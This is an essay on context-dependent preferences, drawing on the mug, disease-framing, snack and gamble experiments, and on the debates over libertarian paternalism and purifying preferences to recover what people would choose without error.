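# Context-dependent preferences, respect for people's choices, and learning human values from behaviour

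## How choices change with wording, setting and the way people are asked

Economists and philosophers mostly use "preference" to mean a person's ranking of two options. Someone prefers tea to coffee if she ranks tea higher, counting everything that matters to her. A choice is an act, and it may not express her ranking. She may take the coffee because she misread the label, and she may prefer Lisbon to Oslo without ever having to choose between them. Since nobody can observe a ranking directly, economists usually infer it from choices. If she takes tea when she could have had coffee on the same terms, they infer that she prefers tea and call this a revealed preference.

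The inference assumes that people have stable preferences that do not vary with context. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) observe in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that neoclassical economics makes this assumption and uses the satisfaction of those preferences as its main standard for judging whether people are better off. Paul Slovic (1995) divides the assumption into two parts in *The Construction of Preference*. Description invariance means that a person's ranking does not depend on the description of the options, and procedure invariance means that it does not depend on the method of asking. A frame is a way of describing or presenting a fixed set of options. For example, "half full" and "half empty" frame the same glass. Both kinds of invariance fail quite often, and when either fails, the person's choices no longer fit a single scale of value that she is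 trying to maximise.

### Mugs, an epidemic, snacks and bets

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students into three groups and asked them about a series of prices between $0 and $9.25. Sellers were given a coffee mug and said whether they would sell it at each price. Choosers were not given a mug and said whether they would rather have one or the cash. Buyers said whether they would pay each price for a mug. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers. Sellers and choosers faced the same outcomes, a mug or some money, yet at $5 the typical seller preferred the mug and the typical chooser preferred the money. Because buyers and choosers gave similar figures, Kahneman and his co-authors attributed the gap to a reluctance to give up what one already has,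 and hardly at all to a reluctance to pay. When the experiment was repeated with 117 students at another university, the medians were $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00. The economist John List (2020), in a review that borrows the original paper's title, reports that later work has supported some of its conclusions and refuted others.

Like ownership, wording can change what people choose. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The sure programme was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under the sure programme 400 people would die,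 while the gamble had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Of these students, 22% chose the sure programme. The two versions went to different students, so the figures do not show anyone reversing a choice. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least 50% of the students (72% minus 22%) would have chosen the sure programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved and the gamble when they were described as deaths.

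Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss weighs less than the one before. When the outcomes are described as lives "saved", people take 600 deaths as the reference point. Saving 200 people for certain then seems more than a third as good as saving 600, so the sure programme looks better. When the outcomes are described as people who will "die", the reference point is no deaths. Losing 400 people for certain then seems more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, so the gamble looks better.

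Unlike the mug and disease experiments, which varied the question, *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) varied how hungry people were likely to be when they answered. Employees at workplaces in Amsterdam chose a free snack for delivery in one week, either a healthy one (an apple or a banana) or an unhealthy one (a chocolate bar, crisps or nuts). Half of the 200 participants chose just after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Within each half, some expected delivery after lunch and others late in the afternoon. Among those expecting a late-afternoon snack, 78% of those who chose in the late afternoon picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who chose after lunch. For delivery after lunch, the figures were 44% and 26%. People allowed for how hungry they would be next week, but their current hunger also affected their choice, even though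 it would have passed by the time the snack arrived.

The oldest of these findings is about how people are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, created pairs of bets with roughly equal average winnings. Each pair had a safer bet, such as a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, and a big-prize bet, such as a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

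If choosing and pricing both express one ranking, the bet that a student picks should also get the higher price. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the big-prize bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the big-prize bet but pricing the safer one higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Weak preferences do not seem to explain the reversals, because students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they picked, and the ratings were as high where they later reversed as where they did not. The pattern also persisted when fourteen students played for money on a roulette wheel and gave each answer three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. They chose the safer bet but priced the other one higher in 32% of pairs, compared with 5% for the opposite combination.

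Such a reversal could arise in two ways. Call the safer bet H and the big-prize bet L, and write C(H) and C(L) for the prices. If each price is a sum the person finds as good as the bet, then her preferences are circular: C(H) is as good as H, she prefers H to L, L is as good as C(L), and C(L) is more money than C(H). If the prices are not such sums, procedure invariance has failed. Slovic describes a later study he did with Tversky and Kahneman that distinguishes the two explanations. They offered people a choice between each bet and a cash amount that lay between their two prices. Someone who priced L above that amount but chose the cash over L had overpriced L by her own standard. Circular preferences explained 10% of the reversals, and failures of procedure invariance explained the other 90%. Overpricing of L accounted for nearly two thirds of all the reversals.

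### Preferences made in the asking

Slovic concludes from this that a person asked to compare two options often has no ranking to look up, and makes one while answering, out of whatever considerations the question brings to mind. He illustrates the idea with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Tversky and Thaler. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last, whose view matches Slovic's, insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic applies this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, houses, surgical treatments and gambles, so his claim still allows that someone may simply remember that she dislikes liquorice.

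The way people are asked about a bet affects their answers largely by directing their attention. Prices and prizes are both sums of money, so asking for a price draws attention to the prize. Someone pricing an attractive bet seems to start from the amount she could win and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. When she chooses between two bets, she has no such starting point, so the odds influence her more.

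Several results fit this account. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the ratio between the two prizes was correlated with which bet received the higher price (.55) but not with which bet people chose (−.03). The difference between the possible losses was strongly correlated with choices (.82) but not with prices. Slovic also reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when experimenters replaced cash prizes with things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, so that prizes and prices were no longer in the same units. In another study, a computer tracked what people looked at. Those who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who did not reverse showed little difference.

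These effects also occur in choices that don't involve gambling. In a problem about road safety, 67% of respondents chose a programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. Other respondents saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that, at the original figures, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people need a reason for a choice, and "it saves more lives" is a good one, whereas filling in a number forces them to trade lives against money. Infante and colleagues explain the snack choices similarly. They suggest that hungry people attend more to whatever would satisfy hunger, so a Mars bar appeals to them more even when they will not eat it for a week. Whether someone whose attention shifts in this way has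 made a mistake is disputed.

### What counts as context

So far "context" has loosely meant whatever affects a choice but shouldn't. In *The view from Manywhere*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) complain that the literature rarely does better, and that attempted definitions tend to be circular because they define context as whatever is irrelevant without saying what makes something relevant. They instead start from the properties of the options and the situation, and distinguish three kinds for a given person. Motivational properties influence what she chooses, known properties are those she is aware of, and relevant properties determine whether one option is better than another for her. Context properties are those that are motivational but not relevant, and a context is a particular combination of their values.

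Their example is a restaurant buffet with several desserts, including a medium-sized, sugar-free cake on a blue plate. The owner has noticed that customers tend to take what is in front, so the cake is placed slightly in front of the other desserts. One customer relates to these four properties of the cake as follows:

| Property of the cake | Does he know of it? | Is it relevant to which dessert is better? | Does it influence his choice? |
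|---|---|---|---|
| Blue plate | Yes | No | No |
| Medium size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No sugar | No | Yes | No |
| Position in front | No | No | Yes |

Only the dessert's position influences the customer without being relevant, so the position is the context. The sugar, by contrast, would matter to him if he knew about it, so in that case he lacks information. The position would remain a context property even if he saw through the owner's trick and still reached for the nearest dessert, because the definition doesn't depend on what he knows.

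The definition fits the experiments well enough. Already holding the mug, reading "die" instead of "saved", being hungry when choosing food for the following week and having to name a price all influence people's answers, but few people would give any of these as a reason for their answer. However, the definition depends heavily on who decides what is relevant. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev define relevance by what matters to the individual, but concede that theorists draw the line in practice and that a customer might think a dessert's location does matter. Calling a preference context-dependent therefore already involves a value judgement, made either on the customer's behalf or with his agreement.

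Lecouteux and Mitrouchev speak of context-dependent preferences wherever any context property exists, but its influence may be too weak to change how a person ranks the options. The customer might have taken the cake even if it had been at the back of the buffet. The term is clearer when kept for preferences that differ between contexts while the options stay the same.

### Constructed, context-dependent, unstable, learned

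A person may construct a preference on the spot, the preference may depend on context, it may be unstable over time, or experience may have changed it. A preference can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, though discussions of these experiments often treat all four as equivalent.

A preference that someone constructs when asked need not be context-dependent, because it can come out the same in different settings. Suppose a woman has no view about two flats until a letting agent asks which she prefers. Flat A scores 8 for light and 3 for nearness to work, and flat B scores 4 and 6. If she gives light a share *w* of the total weight and nearness the rest, flat A leads by 4*w* − 3(1 − *w*), which is 7*w* − 3. This is positive when *w* is above three sevenths, or about 0.43. On a sunny afternoon she might give light a weight of 0.7, and at her desk, with a train timetable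 in front of her, 0.5. Flat A wins both times, by 1.9 and by 0.5. She has constructed the preference twice, and her attention has shifted as Slovic describes, but the ranking is the same. It would reverse only in a setting that took *w* below 0.43. If flat A had scored higher on both light and nearness, no change in the weights could reverse the ranking.

In practice, we seldom know how close the weights are to such a threshold. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, the students' choices and prices put the two bets in the same order about 54% of the time. This is poor evidence that the students had stored rankings, since two unrelated sets of answers with the same overall leanings would have agreed about 49% of the time. It does show that answers can match even when people work them out in different ways. People also don't always choose an option that is better in every respect,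 because they may not see that it is. Tversky and Kahneman offered 86 people a choice between a 25% chance to win $240 with a 75% chance to lose $760, and a 25% chance to win $250 with a 75% chance to lose $750. All 86 took the second gamble. For another 150 people, they split the same gambles into two decisions on one page, and 73% picked the parts that add up to the worse gamble, while only 3% picked the parts that add up to the better one.

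A preference can also depend on context yet stay steady over time. In the mug paper's earlier experiments, students traded the same goods in four or five successive markets, and the gap between sellers' and buyers' valuations persisted throughout. The valuations differed because of who had started with the mug.

Read and van Leeuwen tested whether preferences are stable over time by asking the same people twice. People first chose a snack a week in advance. When the week was up, the researchers brought the snacks and let everyone choose again, without mentioning the earlier answers. The share choosing something unhealthy rose from about 51% to about 83%. Roughly 70 of the 99 people who had asked for fruit switched away from it, and only about five of the other 101 switched to it. Hunger cannot be the whole explanation, because the unhealthy share still rose from 26% to about 70% among those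 who chose after lunch both times.

Read and van Leeuwen's explanation is that people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. In their example, a person counts every benefit that is not immediate at half its value. A healthy option brings her 25 units of benefit at first and 200 later, and an unhealthy one brings 100 at first and 100 later. When she is about to eat, the healthy option is worth 25 + 100 = 125 to her and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150. When she chooses in advance, she halves all the benefits because they are all in the future, so the healthy option is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100. She therefore prefers the unhealthy option when she is about to eat and the healthy one when she chooses in advance, even though she weighs the options in the same way both times.

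Those employees may have learned nothing about chocolate during the week. Experience changes preferences differently, by teaching people what an option is like. Read and van Leeuwen mention a study in which people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. Someone who agrees to do it for a small payment and then refuses the same offer has learned how much it hurts, so we would expect the refusal to last. The shifts that come with constructing a preference seem much briefer. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences changed while they were making a decision and then returned to where they had started, within a week in one experiment and within fifteen minutes in another. By contrast, a customer who tries the sugar-free cake, finds it dull and takes fruit from then on has a lasting new preference, which doesn't depend on where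 the owner puts the cake.

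## The argument that such choices do not deserve respect

A sceptic could argue that there is no reason to defer to a choice that a change of layout would have reversed. For example, a cafeteria customer might pick the cake at the front of the counter, but would have picked something else if the food had been arranged differently.

1. She chose the cake over the fruit, but she would have chosen the fruit if the two had changed places, and she herself thinks that their places have no bearing on which is better.
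2. If a feature that she thinks irrelevant would have reversed her choice, there is no fact about which of the two she prefers.
3. To respect a choice is to defer to the preference behind it.
4. So there is nothing in her choice of the cake to respect.

This is the local form of the argument, since it applies only to choices that really would have flipped. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one premise.

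Most of the experiments used different people for each version of a question, so we rarely know that the opening premise is true of a particular person. But some people surely would have chosen differently if asked another version, which is all the sceptic's argument requires.

Inferring from a flip that someone has no preference at all is more doubtful. Infante and colleagues point to energy markets in which rival suppliers sell exactly the same product on different tariffs. The tariffs are complicated, so customers' choices vary and often miss the cheapest option, but nobody doubts that they would rather pay less. We can identify the mistake because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. Infante and colleagues see nothing comparable for the mug or the Mars bar. In those cases we can't simply assume that there is a hidden preference behind the inconsistent choices.

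Even then, someone who has no ranking of two options may want things that bear on both. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, develops this idea from the work of the economist Douglas Bernheim. On this view, people have desires about the attributes of options, such as taste, health and cost, and combine them into a preference when they have to choose. Suppose a customer can have a snack that is healthy and tasty but expensive, one that is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, or one that is cheap and healthy but bland. Her desires may be too imprecise to settle which is best, and she may take whichever is at eye level. But an expensive, unhealthy and bland snack would satisfy those desires less than any of the three, and a caterer who gave her that one would be ignoring what she wants. So there can be something to respect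 even when there is no fact about which option she prefers.

One can also reject the premise about what respect is. If the customer had picked the cake over the fruit by tossing a coin, her choice would not reflect a preference, but a stranger who swapped her cake for fruit would still owe her an explanation. Whether that is because the decision was hers to make depends on whether we are supposed to respect the choice or the preference.

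### From some choices to all of them

The local argument does not apply to customers who would take the cake wherever it stood. A more ambitious sceptic makes the global argument that these customers' preferences deserve no respect either, because they come from the same process. People form both steady and unsteady preferences by attending to some attributes and weighing them against others. On this view, a steady preference is just one that no irrelevant feature happened to change.

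The best evidence for the global form is *Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003). They showed 55 business students six products and asked them whether they would buy each for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines more than the other.

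An arbitrary first choice can lead to orderly later ones. Suppose a student could settle on any price from $5 to $30 as the most she would pay for the ordinary wine, and any price from $10 to $50 for the rare one. At $25 she could accept or refuse either bottle. If she accepts the ordinary one, then to be consistent she must also accept the rare one at $25, and her maximum for either can't be below that. Her later choices will fit together, and an economist observing them would infer a stable preference, although she could just as easily have refused at the start.

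Ignorance of the goods doesn't explain the effect. In another experiment, Ariely and his co-authors played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second sound, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named, nine times, the smallest payment they would accept for hearing it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was about 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group, though everyone had just heard the sound.

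So consistent choices do not prove that a preference existed before the first choice. This strengthens the global sceptic's case, but the experiments showed that the rate at which people exchange goods for money was arbitrary, while their ranking of keyboard over trackball survived the manipulation. But in a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005), the same researchers found that people sometimes have no prior sense even of whether an experience is good or bad. How common such cases are is disputed. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson, whose position *The Synthesis of Preference* summarises, holds that researchers have used methods that make the effects as likely as possible, and so have overstated how far preferences are constructed. He holds that inherent preferences are common and important.

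Even if Simonson is wrong and people construct every preference they have, the global conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who adds in her head uses the same method for 12 + 13 as for a long column of figures, but her mistakes with the column are no reason to doubt her answer to 12 + 13. The sceptic can fairly reply that sums, unlike preferences, have right answers whatever anyone thinks. But a person's desires about attributes supply at least a partial standard for her preferences, since they count against preferring an option that is worse in every way she cares about.

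The two forms of the argument also rest on different objections. The objection to the customer's choice was that a feature she thinks irrelevant would have reversed it. That isn't true of someone who would take the cake from any position, so the global sceptic has to argue that being constructed is enough to disqualify a preference. This objection applies to much more than choices. Infante and colleagues note that when people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, they also give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. A sceptic who dismisses everything people construct in this way therefore can't rely on their reports of happiness instead.

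### The cafeteria

The best-known argument in this area is narrower. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), the lawyer Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put something first. She could choose the order she thinks would leave customers best off, choose at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own.

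Opponents of paternalism would favour the last of these. Sunstein and Thaler answer that it is much harder than it sounds, because customers often lack well-formed preferences, meaning firm preferences that existed before the director arranged the food. If the order significantly affects what people take, their true preferences "do not formally exist", so the director has nothing to copy. They call the anti-paternalist position incoherent in an important respect, because the director can't avoid affecting customers' choices.

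Sunstein and Thaler make the same case about pensions. In one study, initial enrolment in a savings plan rose from 49% to 86% when the employer began enrolling everyone who did not decline, instead of asking employees to sign up. Few households can work out how much they ought to save. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that where the default determines the choice, it is meaningless to ask what most employees would do. They argue that requiring everyone to make an active choice doesn't avoid the problem, because some people would rather not choose and the employer would be overriding that wish.

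Part of this argument is surely right. The food has to go in some order, and any order will influence what customers choose. If a customer simply takes whatever comes first, there is no fact about what she would choose on her own, so a director cannot decide the order by deferring to that choice.

But Sunstein and Thaler's pension figures suggest that many people did have a view of their own. If the employees before and after the change were alike, and automatic enrolment put nobody off, then 49% would have joined under either rule, 14% would have stayed out under either rule, and the default decided for the other 37%. Its effect on this last group does not prove that they had no preference. In another of Sunstein and Thaler's examples, their university let staff pay for parking out of untaxed income, and made this the default. They think that every employee would prefer it, since parking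 cost as much as $1,200 a year. They also suspect that many of their colleagues, and probably they themselves, would have gone on paying more if they had needed to return a form to switch. In that case the default would have governed what people did even though everyone's preference was clear.

It also does not follow that paternalism is inevitable. Sunstein and Thaler define a paternalistic policy as one that attempts to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off. A director who arranges the food at random influences choices without attempting to make anyone better off. Sunstein and Thaler dismiss this option by asking whether anyone would advocate it. Perhaps nobody would, but a policy can be unattractive and still be coherent. In *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism* (2008), Robert Sugden offers markets as another alternative. He argues that they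 operate on a principle of mutual advantage, which is not paternalistic and does not require coherent preferences.

The director who wants to leave customers best off also faces a difficulty, because if they have no preferences, she can't use their preferences to measure how well off they are. Thoma attributes a version of this objection to Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, and replies that a person's desires about health, taste and cost can provide the standard even if that person hasn't ranked the snacks. The reply seems correct, but it helps the anti-paternalist just as much, who can ask the director to defer to those same desires. Where those desires don't settle which snack is best, the director has to rely on her own judgement, which framing can also affect. Sunstein and Thaler themselves report that people are far more likely to agree to a medical procedure when they hear that 90% of patients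 are alive after five years than that 10% are dead, and that the effect is just as large among doctors.

Sunstein and Thaler still think a customer's choice counts for something. They want her to be free to walk past the fruit and take the cake. They accept that autonomy carries weight of its own, although they think it would be "fanatical" to let it trump every consideration of welfare in settings like these. Their argument concerns which food the director should put first, before anyone has chosen, and does not justify overriding a choice the customer has made.

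### Three principles and a conflict

What the director can infer from inconsistent choices depends on how she thinks choice and welfare are related. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev distinguish three principles about this relation. *x* Cₖ *y* means that a person chooses *x* over *y* in context *k*, and *x* ≻ₖ *y* means that *x* is better than *y* for that person in that context. The principles are as follows.

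- Normative individualism: what is better for a person must be tied to her own choices. *x* ≻ₖ *y* only if *x* Cⱼ *y* in at least one context *j*, and *x* ≻ₖ *y* if *x* Cⱼ *y* in every context *j*.
- Normative context-independence: what is better for her does not vary with context. ≻ⱼ = ≻ₖ for all contexts *j* and *k*.
- Consumer sovereignty: what she chooses in a context is what is better for her there. Cₖ = ≻ₖ for every context *k*.

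If a person's choices never vary with context, normative individualism implies the other two principles. She chooses the same option in every context, so that option is better for her in every context. Traditional welfare economics assumed that choices were consistent in this way, so it didn't need to decide between the principles.

Now let *x* be the cake and *y* the fruit. In context 1 the cake is in front and she takes it, so *x* C₁ *y*. In context 2 the fruit is in front and she takes it, so *y* C₂ *x*. By consumer sovereignty, *x* ≻₁ *y* and *y* ≻₂ *x*. By normative context-independence, ≻₁ and ≻₂ are the same ranking, which would place the cake both above and below the fruit. That is impossible, so we must reject one of the two principles.

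We can't determine from normative individualism alone which option is better for her. She chooses each option in some context and neither in every context, so its conditions allow the cake to be better, the fruit to be better, or each to be better in the context where she chooses it. If we keep context-independence, one of her choices was an error, but we can't tell which from the choices alone. If we keep sovereignty instead, neither choice was an error, and what is better for her changes when someone rearranges the counter. That is hard to believe, especially when a seller has arranged the counter to exploit her.

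The local sceptic infers that a chooser with no single ranking that holds in both contexts has no preference. This inference now looks less secure, because the sceptic assumes that a preference must be the same in every context to count as one. A defender of consumer sovereignty would say that the chooser has two preferences, one for each layout. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept that her choices vary.

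All three principles concern welfare, but people also defend respect for choices on other grounds, and the sceptic has to defeat each ground separately. Some hold that satisfying a person's preferences in itself makes her life go better. Others hold only that her preferences are good evidence of what is good for her. On a third view, the decision belongs to her, so others should defer to it even when she chooses badly. For Sugden, what matters is that she has the opportunity to get whatever she may turn out to want, whether or not her wants are consistent.

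## Respecting what people would prefer without error

Suppose a cafeteria customer with a nut allergy chooses cake over fruit because she does not know that the cake contains almonds, and it makes her ill. Her case counts against the simple view that people are better off whenever they get what they prefer, but it also suggests how to repair that view. She wants to avoid an allergic reaction far more than she wants cake, so she would have preferred the fruit if she had known about the almonds. On the repaired view, her life goes better when her purified preferences are satisfied, meaning the preferences she would have without errors of information, reasoning, attention or self-control.

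The view has advantages over two rivals with which Fumagalli (2025) contrasts it in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Mental-state theories hold that people are well off when they have experiences such as pleasure, and objective-list theories hold that goods such as health and friendship benefit people whether or not they want them. Suppose a man's friends secretly despise him but always treat him warmly. His experiences are as pleasant as if they liked him, so a mental-state theory has trouble explaining what he lacks. A preference theory can explain that he lacks the real friends he wanted, since a preference is satisfied only if the thing preferred actually happens, whatever the person feels. An objective-list theory can explain this case too, but it implies that friendship would also benefit a contented hermit who fully understands it and does not want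 it. On a preference theory, whether friendship would benefit the hermit depends on whether he wants it.

Fumagalli distinguishes three versions of the theory. The first counts the preferences people actually have, including mistaken ones. The second counts ideal preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli rejects both and defends a third, which counts informed preferences, those people are able to form from accurate information and careful judgement. Informed preferences can rest on incomplete information and even be partly inconsistent.

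Economists who write about nudges have usually relied on something closer to the ideal version. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein say that they want to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues take this to mean the judgements people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Sometimes we don't need to imagine such a person, because we already know what the actual person wants. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein describes Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets. His doctor texts him reminders, which he is glad to get, and he takes the medicine. It is much harder to know what someone wants when she has forgotten nothing and still chooses differently in different frames.

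### Subtracting the bias

A simple formula captures what purification tries to do in these harder cases:

*U*(*x*, *f*) = *V*(*x*) + *b*(*x*, *f*)

Here *x* is an option and *f* is the frame in which the person considers it. *U* is the utility that her choices in that frame imply, *V* is the option's utility according to her purified preferences, and *b* is the bias that the frame adds. Since *V* does not depend on *f*, her purified preferences are the same in every frame. Suppose fruit is worth 6 to a customer and cake 5, and whichever is in front gets a bonus of 2. She takes the cake when it is in front (7 against 6) and the fruit when that is in front (8 against 5). Someone who knows the size of the bonus can subtract it and conclude that she really prefers fruit.

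Infante and colleagues discuss a serious attempt to do this with data, published in 2001 by the economists Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker. In their example, a physician has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical gambles with her health. Her answers conflict with expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The physician can't ask her to reconsider, so Bleichrodt and his co-authors fit her answers to cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Tversky and Kahneman's account of gains and losses. This theory adds to expected utility a loss-aversion parameter, which makes losses count for more than equal gains, and a weighting function, which turns each probability into a decision weight that may be larger or smaller. The physician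 then removes both, keeps the utilities, and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

Suppose an operation has a 60% chance of adding five years to a patient's life and a 40% chance of taking four years off it, and each year is worth the same to her. Her answers imply that she counts losses double, gives a 60% chance of a gain a weight of 0.5, and gives a 40% chance of a loss a weight of 0.4. Compared with no operation, she values the operation at 0.5 × 5 − 2 × 0.4 × 4 = −0.7, so she would refuse it. With losses counted once and the actual probabilities used as weights, the value is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.4, so the physician operates.

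Suppose the survey had instead described the same outcomes as years gained over the worst possible result. Refusing would bring four years for certain, and the operation would bring a 60% chance of nine. She would value the operation 0.5 more than refusing (0.5 × 9 − 4) and would accept it. The corrected figure, 0.6 × 9 − 4, is again 1.4.

| How the survey describes the outcomes | Operation's lead in her answers (*U*) | Corrected lead (*V*) | Bias (*b*) |
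|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses from her present prospects | −0.7 | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Gains over the worst result | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.9 |

The method turns a patient's two conflicting answers into the single recommendation a physician needs, but only because the physician has decided in advance which parts of the patient's thinking are bias. The physician can't determine that from the answers alone. Suppose a single student would ask $7.12 for the coffee mug as a seller but value it at $3.12 as a chooser. If the mug is really worth $3.12 to her, selling adds a bias of $4. If it is worth $7.12, choosing subtracts $4. If it is worth $5.12, each frame distorts her valuation by $2. Whatever value we pick for *V*, the formula fits if we set *b* equal to *U* − *V*. We therefore need some independent reason to call one of the valuations a mistake.

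Infante and colleagues look for such a reason in a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In one situation, people choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, they choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first situation and the 10% chance of the larger prize in the second. This combination violates expected utility theory. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, both choices depend on whether 0.11 times the utility of $500,000 exceeds 0.10 times the utility of $2,500,000.

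Prospect theory can explain the combination, because people may give more weight to the step from a 99% chance to certainty than to the step from 10% to 11%. Bleichrodt and his co-authors would correct this as an error. But the people who choose this way only act as if they had false beliefs about the odds. They have just read the probabilities and, if asked, would say that a 1% outcome has a 1% chance. Infante and colleagues conclude that expected utility theory roughly describes what people choose, not how they reason, so departing from it does not show that anyone has reasoned badly.

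They have no objection to a physician who tidies up a patient's answers to make them usable. An economist might similarly give every job seeker in a model one home address, though some real job seekers have two and some have none. But this would not show where those people really lived. Bleichrodt and his co-authors themselves describe some of their assumptions as controversial, "such as the very existence of true underlying preferences", and defend them as the best available when someone has to decide.

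### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they become choices. Nobody believes this literally. In *On the Econ within*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain that by the inner agent they mean only an assumed capacity to form context-independent judgements through error-free reasoning. They object that psychology gives no grounds for assuming this capacity. If people take whatever is in front because they attend to it more, that explains why they take the cake in one layout and the fruit in the other, and calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation.

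A defender could answer that purification describes how people ought to choose, and does not have to explain how they do. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine a perfect chooser. Joe, an ordinary man, takes the cake or the fruit depending on which is more prominent. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and a memory that holds all published information. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. What he knows and cares about may still not settle which is better, all things considered. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whichever is more prominent, and Infante and colleagues can't find any principle of reasoning he would break by taking it.

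One possible answer is that a rational person must have a complete ranking, because otherwise others could exploit him with a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave him worse off. Infante and colleagues point out that someone who refuses every trade can't lose money this way, even though no single ranking explains his choices. Thoma is more open to the idea that reason requires SuperReasoner to settle on a ranking and stick to it. But if he picks the ranking arbitrarily, an economist can't work out which one he would pick. Even if she could, she would not learn what Joe wants, because the decision was arbitrary.

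Infante and colleagues suppose, without proving it, that SuperReasoner's reasons would not settle the choice between cake and fruit. If so, Joe's choice can depend on the layout without being a mistake. Anyone who wants to purify Joe's preference therefore has to show separately that his reasons favour one option. The example does not threaten purification in every case. SuperReasoner would turn down the almond cake, wherever it stood on the counter, if he had the customer's allergy, and he would take Luke's medicine if he had Luke's heart disease.

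### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman thinks we can sometimes show what a person would prefer without error, and he denies that this requires an inner agent. In a 2012 book, he defines a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything a person considers relevant, and he recommends purifying preferences when flaws such as inattention or addiction distort them. He is an unusual supporter of this approach, because he denies that satisfying preferences, even purified ones, is what makes people better off. He values preferences as evidence of what would benefit people. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. For Hausman, these facts are enough to show that Joe would prefer fruit if he were thinking clearly.

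In their reply, Infante and colleagues describe Joe as someone who cares about his health but also about small pleasures, and who thinks that a good life has room for spontaneity as well as resolve. In front of the mirror, he attends to his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he is hungry and thinks that the cake is worth it. If he had left most of his money at home and could afford only the fruit, he might regret that too. Hausman's inference works only if Joe's view in front of the mirror counts as his view in both settings. Asking Joe which setting shows his true self would not help, since his answer could also depend on where he was asked.

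Hausman also suggests running experiments that present the options without bias, for example by making the cake and the fruit equally prominent. That may be possible at a food counter, but Infante and colleagues doubt that it is possible in general. Asking people to choose between two bets and asking them to price each bet both seem fair, yet Lichtenstein and Slovic found that the two methods can produce opposite rankings.

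Other defenders of purification try to avoid any claim about how people reason, since a person's attitudes can be coherent no matter how she came to have them. Fumagalli similarly argues that his conditions of information and consistency do not require any particular psychological process. On this approach, Joe's purified preferences are those of a coherent person who is otherwise as much like Joe as possible. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires him to choose the fruit, knows that the choice is his, and yet intends to take the cake. We can make these attitudes coherent by changing only one of them, replacing his intention to take the cake with an intention to take the fruit.

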